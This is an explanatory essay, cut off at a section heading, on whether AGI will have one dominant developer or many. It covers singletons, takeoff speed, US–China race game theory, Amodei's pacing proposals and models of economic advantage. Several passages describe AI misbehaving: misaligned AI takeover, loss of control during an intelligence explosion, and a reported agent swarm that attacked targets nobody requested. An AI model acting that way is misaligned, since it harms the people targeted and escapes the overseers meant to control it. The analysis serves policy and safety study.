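# A single winner or many: competing models of how AGI is developed and controlled

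## What a single winner and its alternatives mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. Several companies are trying to build it, and governments increasingly treat it as a matter of national power. A common view is that one company or country will build it first and gain a lead that nobody else can close, giving it lasting power over the rest of the world. Some people instead expect many developers to advance together, others expect general capability to come from many narrower systems, and others propose that states build AGI jointly. These views differ on how many AI systems there will be, who will control them and who will own the wealth they produce.

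Researchers define AGI differently. Some require only that a system match people across most mental tasks, while others also require that it act without a person checking each step. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else.

An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers or users intend. A developer whose superintelligent system pursues some other goal has won very little, because the system itself then holds the power.

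An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that occurs when AI improves AI, with each gain speeding the next. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design even better ones.

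### The singleton and the decisive lead

Most of the debate about winners uses two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One is "singleton", which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

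The definition doesn't specify what form the agency takes. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. It need not be a government. Bostrom imagines a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people keep to it, the rest have a selfish reason to join, and a code that spread everywhere and enforced itself could count as a singleton too. A singleton may also contain many independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does. All these forms share the ability to solve global coordination problems.

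One reader raised an early objection to that breadth in the comments under Yudkowsky (2008), *Singletons Rule OK*, complaining that if shared norms are enough, the world is already a singleton. Bostrom's first condition answers most of this objection, because today's international norms cannot stop a great power that has decided to break them.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races, or stop a single state or elite from using a technological lead against everyone else. When an ordinary state adopts a ruinous system, its neighbours overtake it, some of its people leave, and better ideas arrive from abroad. A bad singleton is dangerous because it has no neighbours, so none of this happens. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating life will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands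 to chiefdoms to nation states. That trend is real but only weakly supports his prediction, because it is also consistent with growth that stops at a handful of large blocs.

A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. It describes a lead, where "singleton" describes an order, and the one does not automatically produce the other. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favoured launching or threatening a first strike to keep it that way. In 1946 Washington offered, in the Baruch Plan, to give up its monopoly to an international agency, and Stalin refused. No singleton followed by either road. (Some participants in the online reading group on Bostrom's work run by Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence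 7*, doubted that the advantage was decisive at all, given how much destruction the Soviet Union had already survived.)

Bostrom lists what holds human organisations back in such a position: aversion to risk, the fear that a smaller faction will turn on its fellow conspirators, and the lives that would be lost. A superintelligent system might have none of these restraints, and a large enough technical lead would reduce the loss of life whoever held it. Even so, claiming that a country will build AGI first is different from claiming that it could then dominate the world, or that it would. A singleton could also arise without a winner, by treaty or by the slow spread of norms.

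### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The dispute over one winner or many took its modern shape in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their live debate in 2011. "Foom" was their word for an explosion of capability inside a single project.

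Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He saw little reason to believe such a business plan. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could speed their own improvement. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it had lost most of its funding by the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Earlier revolutions fit this explanation. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and half from their neighbours copying them and intermarrying with them. Edinburgh gained something from its early part in the Industrial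 Revolution, but it needed the rest of Europe to trade with.

Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong comparisons. The human brain did the inventing in every earlier revolution, and none of its inventions had redesigned the brain itself. An AI system could rewrite its own design, so past growth rates would no longer be much of a guide. Yudkowsky's preferred precedent was the arrival of human intelligence, when one species left its rivals far behind. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team with a few deep insights and a program that could improve itself. In 2011 Yudkowsky added that AI projects borrowed little from one another, so they resembled separate species more than firms in a trading economy.

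Near the end of their 2008 exchange, Hanson read Yudkowsky as predicting growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky rejected the figure and sketched some years of work up to a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the system mastered nanotechnology, and more after that. Yudkowsky said the core argument would still hold if the explosion took two years. Hanson replied that if the system became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

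So even a slower explosion could produce a single winner if the project could keep its secret. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had much data. Hanson reasoned from three past transitions and Yudkowsky from the origins of life and of human minds, and much of their disagreement was about which events were relevant comparisons. Hanson granted that a sudden local explosion was possible and that somebody should work on it.

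### Why the expected speed matters so much

Bostrom later turned the dispute into a comparison between the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the time gap between the leading project and the next. If the takeoff lasts days and the gap is months, the leader finishes before the follower starts, but if the takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it side by side. To get a sense of how long the gap might be, Bostrom looked at six technology races between the superpowers. The follower was about one month behind in human spaceflight, 49 months with the fission bomb and 60 months with multiple-warhead missiles.

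The middle case is less obvious. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead of the follower, so their takeoffs overlap for six months. Suppose also that the first nine months are slow, because people still do most of the work, and the last three are fast, because the AI system does most of it. The leader then reaches superintelligence three months before the follower enters the fast phase, and a gap in capability that looked modest at the start has become enormous.

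Bostrom's simple model shows where the acceleration comes from:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O the effort and skill that go into improving it, and R its resistance to improvement. If R stays constant at k and the system supplies all the effort itself, so that O = I, then intelligence grows exponentially, as e^(t/k). If R instead falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential. In Bostrom's example, outside researchers double a system's capability every 18 months until the system contributes as much to its own improvement as they do. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months capability has risen a thousandfold. The result depends heavily on how R behaves, which Bostrom conceded was poorly understood around the human level.

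*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives separate estimates of the feedback from AI improving software, chip designs and chip production. Better software can feed back into AI progress within about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. Better chip designs take many months to reach factories and yield chips in quantity, and new chip factories take years to build. Software alone sustains an accelerating explosion only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output. The paper's central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of effort, but the range of 0.4 to 3.6 falls on both sides of the threshold of 1, and the paper puts the chance of acceleration at about 50%.

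Their more useful result is that power would be spread more widely if progress were slower and more physical, because the leader would have to deal with more people. An explosion in software alone would most likely start in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If progress also needed better chips, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have a share. If it needed many more factories and robots, power would spread across the industrial base, and China and the Gulf states would probably matter more.

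Whether one actor comes to dominate depends on more than the speed of takeoff. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues from historical analogies that a gradual takeoff could also produce a dominant power. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented in Grace's reading group, held nearly the opposite view. He thought very fast change might well give someone a decisive lead, especially if it came as a surprise, but that short of that there was little reason to treat AI as exceptional. In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that narrow the gap between the leader and its rivals, including leaks of information, shared technical standards, antitrust law and firms' dependence on one another for supplies. Governments and companies can deliberately strengthen or weaken most of these.

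### How many of what?

Writers call a world unipolar if it has one dominant centre of power and multipolar if it has several that must take each other into account. When discussing AI, they tend to use "multipolar" without distinguishing between how many AI systems there are, how many organisations build them, and how many people or states hold the resulting power. For example, Yudkowsky explained the proposition debated in 2011 as being about whether "a very small nucleus" would control all the resources, but much of the argument was about how many projects would make the discoveries.

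A firm could train one very capable model and run forty thousand copies of it as agents, with some writing software, some negotiating contracts, and some checking the others' work. There would be many systems but still only one developer, and if no regulator or rival could constrain the firm, its board would hold all the power.

A country could have eight AI companies, each with its own models and customers, competing hard on price. A law could let its government decide what each company may train and whom it may serve, and take over any of their systems at a day's notice. The government would then hold power over all eight developers. If no other country had comparable AI, the world might be close to a singleton, even with a competitive market for AI.

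The atomic bomb is a precedent for one group building a technology and another controlling it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them in construction or building operations. The scientists who designed the bomb answered to the US military, the military to the government, and the government to an electorate that made up, by Bostrom's estimate, about a tenth of the world's adults.

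Each count also bears on a different danger. A large number of systems is weak protection against a common failure, because thousands of agents may be copies of one model and share its flaws. The number of developers affects how hard they race and which precautions they skip. Whether anyone can resist an abuse of the technology depends on the number of independent power holders. Even if many AI agents kept each other in check, control might therefore still rest with a few people. Patchwork AGI, meaning general capability that arises from many narrower agents working together, has many systems by definition, but one company could own them all.

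### What a framing does

In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson (2008) also worried about how people describe new technology. Every new technology leaves some people better off than others, so anyone can call it a contest, and call the contest a total war against an enemy who will accept nothing short of victory. People who believe this will refuse to share the technology, tolerate little dissent at home and do almost anything to get it first. A group that expects its rivals to think this way may have to act the same way, so the belief tends to make itself true. Hanson noted that most competition takes place within a system of peace and property, where the winners rarely do the losers much harm. Anyone who thinks a particular technology is different needs a reason other than the size of its effects.

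In the comments under *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky objected that he had said nothing about war. He had claimed that one project's capability might jump far ahead of the others, and Hanson had inferred total war from that. Yudkowsky is right that the inference doesn't follow, since someone who came to expect such jumps could just as well ask how to avoid a war. But Hanson's warning was about how people behave once they believe they are in a war, and it applies whether or not the forecast about the technology is correct.

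Calling AGI a race means choosing the competitors, the prize and the finish line, and any argument about policy depends heavily on these choices. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, the rival is the Chinese Communist Party, the prize is a decisive military advantage, and every month of lead counts. On those premises, faster development and tighter secrecy at American laboratories seem close to unavoidable. If the competitors are companies and the prize is market share, the natural remedy is antitrust law. If the main threat is a misaligned system, Washington and Beijing have a common problem and a reason to slow down together. Policy also depends on whether there is a finish line, a moment after which second place becomes worthless. Without one, a lead of a few months is worth some money and influence, and a developer can use part of it for testing.

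A framing can be accurate. The United States and Nazi Germany were at war when the Manhattan Project began. But calling something a race implies three factual claims: that the rival is also competing, that the prize exists, and that whoever reaches it first can keep it.

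## The national race to AGI and the argument against it

In American politics, the race to AGI nearly always means the United States against China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of this idea to the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired. In 2021 the commission warned that the country was unprepared for China's progress and called for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on semiconductors. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo describes how, around the same time, a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry that China, an authoritarian state, might reach AGI first.

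### The case for getting there first

The fullest argument for racing is *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then make decades of technical progress in a much shorter time. He compared the military consequences to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons perhaps twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's destroyed a large army with few losses of its own. If automated research can open a gap that wide in a year or two, a country that starts a year late could be as outmatched as Iraq was.

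Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead makes AI safer, which is probably the stronger part of his case. A project two years ahead of its rivals can use some of that time to examine a worrying model, which a project only two months ahead cannot do. On this view, anyone who cares about safety should want a democracy to be well ahead.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative for the United States and its allies, but its reasons are broader than Aschenbrenner's. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Countries can have these advantages to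 different degrees, and much of the plan describes ordinary economic competition as a race.

Officials still talk about AI as a race. *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, a Brookings Institution podcast (Hass, 2026), opens with clips that include Interior Secretary Doug Burgum insisting that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump from September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

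The AI company Anthropic has made a more careful case for an American lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the former White House official Matt Pottinger called for faster development and strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), published in The Wall Street Journal. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies set the rules for AI and are best placed to engage with China on safety. In the other, Washington leaves loopholes in its chip controls, Chinese firms catch up or overtake, and authoritarian governments use the best models for automated repression.

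The strongest argument for racing is that there is a fair chance China will start racing, even if it isn't today, and that the prize is so large that the losers could never recover. Losing would therefore be worse than racing unnecessarily, which would waste money. The weak point is the assumption that wasted money would be the main harm from an unnecessary race.

### What Amodei asks for now

Amodei has since changed his mind about speed, though not about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) calls for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody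 had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic committed to do alone. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. With today's models, he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

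*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), however, quotes and criticises a passage that limits the slowdown. According to the passage, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and might allow China to dominate democracies militarily. As in Aschenbrenner's essays, the lead is time that the leader can spend on safety.

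By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for it: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI unchecked), and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants the US government to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He wants the United States to stay ahead while moving more slowly than it could, so he is not simply an advocate of racing.

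Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the first essay, but objects that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Supporters of racing objected that a slowdown would help China, as the title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead, because its real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, not being a few months ahead in research. That advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or matter less if China pooled its computing power and the United States could not.

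Bauschard asks what a country must be ahead in to lead the race. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories using AI and better cyber defences. This makes Amodei's plan harder to carry out, because a government that intends to use the time its lead provides to work on safety has to know how large the lead is.

### The assumptions and the payoffs

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, offer the most systematic case against racing, and they begin by granting their opponents a great deal. They define a racer as an actor whose decisions about advanced AI come mainly from the goal of getting AGI sooner than others. Such an actor avoids rules that would slow its own work and tries to slow its rivals. (Amodei's current position keeps only the effort to slow rivals.)

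They find that the race view rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that a country that controls AGI while its competitors don't will have a decisive strategic advantage, that other countries' security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is already racing or probably will. Supporters add that good AGI would bring large benefits, which are better gained early. They also argue that alignment researchers need advanced systems to study, so slowing AI would slow their work.

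Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the resulting choice in a payoff table, which they revise three times as their argument proceeds. In each pair of numbers, the first is the first country's payoff and the second is its rival's, except where only one country races.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only one races (racer, other) | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The race view as its supporters see it | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
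| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A decisive advantage is also less likely | 3, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5, 5 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The starting version is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

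The reduction from 2 to 1 comes from the dangers of a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI by whoever controls it, a preventive war to stop a rival, a build-up of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems without anyone individually intending it. Technical alignment directly addresses only the first. The others need laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build and are harder to build during a secretive race.

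They discuss nuclear weapons in the most detail. AI that could locate submarines and mobile missiles would make a disarming first strike more plausible, and a government that feared such a strike would have to act on more ambiguous warnings. This could happen without a race, but governments in a race have less time to agree on precautions. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues instead that accelerating AGI development could increase strategic stability.

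A race would also undermine technical safety work. Much of this work consists of tests to detect when a system has become dangerous, and these are of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

These are good reasons to think a race would be worse than its supporters expect, but they don't give either country a reason to stop racing. If each country gets 1 instead of 2 when both race, a country whose rival holds back still gets 4 by racing and 3 by not racing. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by not racing. Racing is still the dominant strategy, and the outcome is now worse for both countries.

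The next revision nearly removes the trap. If a decisive advantage is less likely, racing alone is worth 3, the same as mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is correct if "dominant" means strictly dominant. But racing is still weakly dominant, because it is never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race.

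Only the last version changes the decision. Mutual restraint is now worth 5, so a country that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, while a country that expects its rival to race should still race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. On these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will race is below two thirds, but that figure is only illustrative because the payoffs are meant to show an order, not exact sizes. The extra value comes from the cooperation and deterrence that the paper recommends, so the table supports them only once someone has shown that they can work.

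### Whether one country's choice changes the other's

Section 5 of the paper responds to the objection that if China is going to race anyway, most of the danger already exists, and an American race adds only a little to it while making a Chinese victory less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what, and reply that no government is ever certain of this.

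Their main reason is that racing changes what a rival believes. A country that races may persuade its rival that racing is the only protection, or that mutual restraint has become impossible. If it holds back, it can still influence its rival by offering cooperation or threatening sabotage. They add that in 2025 the world was not yet in a true race, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many of the best models.

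This argument does avoid the table's conclusion, but it does so by changing the game. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, the players choose at the same time and neither choice affects the other. If Beijing can watch what Washington does and respond, the United States has to compare how likely China is to race in each case. Using the second row of the table, restraint is the better choice if an American race would raise the chance of a Chinese one by more than a third. The United States should therefore hold back if racing would raise that chance from 30% to 80%, but not if it would raise it only from 80% to 90%. So the argument depends on how Chinese leaders respond to American behaviour, which the payoffs don't include.

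In a footnote, the paper mentions but sets aside another way out of the race. Human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If the outcome in which both countries race were worth less than 0, a country that knew its rival was racing would do better to stay out. That would require the second racer to add a lot to the danger the first had already created, and it isn't clear how much it would add.

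### RAND's model of the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report for the policy research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon try to describe the same choice without favouring either side. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which shifts resources away from reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is between zero and a half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the harm from catastrophes such as misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

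The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the expected gain from accelerating while the other country keeps to the baseline. Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, so this gain is 1.2. If c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and each ends up with 6, when mutual restraint would have given it 7. If c is 2, a country that breaks away from mutual restraint gets 6.2 instead of 7. The game is then a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

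Because x cannot fall below zero, a shared danger that costs more than half of A − B is always enough to make restraint stable. The danger therefore does not have to be as large as the whole advantage of being first.

Risk alone is enough to remove the dilemma in RAND's model, but not in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first revision. This is because RAND's model lowers the payoff for a country that accelerates alone, whereas the revised table lowers payoffs only when both countries race. A country racing alone probably does create some danger, and if that danger is large enough, neither country has an incentive to race while the other holds back.

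However, under RAND's assumptions, a country always benefits from matching a rival's acceleration. Both countries suffer the loss c, which represents the risk of catastrophe, as soon as one of them accelerates, and the loss doesn't grow if the other does too. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations. If a second racer made catastrophe more likely, a country might do better to stay slow even when its rival races.

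They also model a race that lasts many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect ordinary returns from their progress so far. Let C be the return to each when both restrain themselves and F the return to one that accelerates alone. For countries that fix their strategy at the start, restraint is stable if

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

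The fraction at the front is one ninth when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in a given round, and 1 when the chance is 50%. So if the prize outweighs the danger, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is also when it would matter most. When AGI is far off, two countries can sustain restraint by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, provided that mutual restraint leaves them better off in the meantime than mutual acceleration.

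That threat works only if each country can detect cheating. In every version of the game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too, so Abraham and colleagues' practical advice focuses mainly on verification and a shared understanding of the risks. The model cannot estimate those risks. It also assumes that AGI will certainly arrive, that the two countries have the same payoffs and information, and that governments direct their companies. The last assumption fits neither country well, and it is especially doubtful for the United States, where AI companies compete for customers and investors.

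### How large a lead would have to be

All these models depend on a prize for coming first, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it is as large as the case for racing requires. They picture AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. Supporters of racing seem to expect that, at some level, a country could dominate any rival one level below. But a one-level lead may never be enough, and a country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

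Military power also depends on having many weapons, and robots and factories improve more slowly than software. A country with a brilliant drone design still has to build the drones in large numbers. A wide lead might compensate for this, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see several ways for a country that is behind to prevent such a lead. It can train its own system on a leading model's answers (distillation) or steal the model. On a scale of five security levels, where the highest withstands the best-resourced state attackers, they put AI companies at two or three. A desperate government could also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

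A country that steals a model gets its capability but still needs chips to run it. Parrack points out that more computing power means more AI researchers working in parallel, and more AI workers across the economy and the military. A country that stole the leader's model but had only a ninth of its chips would have equally good AI but could run far less of it.

The best reply in favor of racing is that automated AI research could put the leader many levels ahead before anyone had time to respond. Amodei's account of the summer of 2026 makes this harder to dismiss. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Iraq also depends on this claim, because a one-year lead can equal decades of progress only if progress speeds up that much.

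Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a country has a decisive advantage only if it controls the systems that provide that advantage, and that it is most likely to lose control of them during an intelligence explosion. This answer is sound, but one project's systems could still get far ahead of everyone else's, so there might be a single winner that isn't a government.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more organised form of sabotage, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each power would threaten to disable any project that aimed at superintelligence, so none would try. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could provide extra time but probably wouldn't last, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until dangerous projects no longer needed large, visible data centres. If projects became hard to sabotage with cyberattacks, missiles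 would be the only option left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided on whether anyone should pursue this strategy, and much more confident about cooperation.

*Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, concludes that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant (CNAS, 2026). The report, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sets out five mechanisms by which Washington or Beijing might gain or lose influence as AGI emerges. It offers a framework for thinking about the competition and does not forecast who would win.

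### Whether China is racing

Most of the available evidence suggests that China's government has priorities other than AGI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House of Representatives committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. According to this testimony, they want AI as a general-purpose technology and support the whole chain of production from chips to applications. RAND's report similarly notes that the United States is more focused on building the most advanced models, while China may be more focused on spreading their use. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, looked in 2025 for signs of a Chinese race to AGI and found none in public rhetoric or in the available evidence on investment. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

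The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin goes further. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, an episode of Lindsay's podcast for the Council on Foreign Relations, he dismisses as a misunderstanding the belief that China would race on if the United States slowed down. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because the fact that a government isn't racing today is fairly weak evidence of what it would do if it saw a chance to take the lead.

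Outsiders may also struggle to tell the two strategies apart. A government that wanted AI mainly for its factories and hospitals would still build data centres, subsidise chips and encourage its companies to train better models, and a secret AGI programme would leave little public evidence. Even so, the record undermines the confident claim that Beijing is already committed to an all-out race for AGI, which makes American restraint look pointless.

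American success could also change China's aims. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. A large American lead might then be most dangerous just before it became decisive, which is a serious problem for the view that a bigger lead always means more safety.

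### The talks of September and November 2026

The two governments began to discuss these dangers directly in 2026. After President Xi's state visit to the United States in September, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Amodei welcomed the hotline in his November essay. It could help if an AI system caused damage that one country mistook for an attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

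Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

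The two leaders have publicly accepted that they share a danger, which in RAND's terms could raise both countries' estimates of c. They have not announced a limit on the pace of development or a way to verify compliance, and RAND's model suggests that restraint would be fragile without verification. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any pacing agreement that would keep it permanently in second place. Amodei's proposal is close to that kind of agreement, because it keeps the export controls and slows American companies only as far as their lead allows.

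## When an early lead becomes permanent: the RAND model

How much a country loses by coming second in AGI depends on what happens to the leader's advantage afterwards. In the game described above, RAND's researchers gave a fixed value, B, to adopting the technology later than a rival, and left open how the follower would fare in later decades. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) addresses this with a model of two economies in which a head start either fades or compounds.

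Past technological leads have tended to fade. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter article with the same title as the report, Sytsma points out that Britain lost its monopoly on industrial machinery despite efforts to keep it, and that American dominance in semiconductors also eroded. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. But a country can match its rival's best model and still have far fewer firms using it.

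A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer catch up. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, it concerns income, and a country could have one without being able or willing to coerce anyone. The lead can start small, but it must reinforce itself, so a large lead that is shrinking doesn't qualify.

### The gaps between leader and follower

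Sytsma tracks four gaps between the leader and the follower. Technology quality, x, is how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI. Deployment, z, is how much labour the economy gets from its AI systems on top of its people. Hardware, h, is the capacity to run those systems, and k is all other capital per person. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader's level is twice the follower's, and 4.6 means it is a hundred times the follower's.

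With capital's share of income at 0.3, the gap in income per person is

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

Suppose the leader has technology twice as good as the follower's and, because of AI, 50% more effective labour per person, but both countries have the same capital. The leader's income is about 2.2 times the follower's. Its higher productivity also raises the return on investment, and once capital has fully adjusted, its income is three times the follower's. Sytsma simulates a fast regime, in which this adjustment is immediate, and a slow one, in which the leader has to build up the capital through saving. With 10% depreciation, half the adjustment takes about ten years in the slow regime.

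Three equations describe how the gaps change over time:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

| Parameter | What it does | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Closes the technology gap if negative (copying), widens it if positive (AI improving AI) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
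| λz | Closes the deployment gap as the follower adopts AI too | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Closes the hardware gap as the follower builds | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning by doing: wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | Holds deployment back when it outruns hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | Turns higher income into more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

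The evidence behind these ranges is uneven. Sytsma takes λz from the spread of smartphones, which went from 10% to 50% adoption in four years, and λh from the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The low end of the range for μ is roughly the share of world output that currently goes into cloud infrastructure, and the high end is a wartime mobilisation of 10% of GDP. There is no precedent for β and ρ, and Sytsma chose the range from 0 to 1 to avoid ruling anything out.

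### When the gaps close

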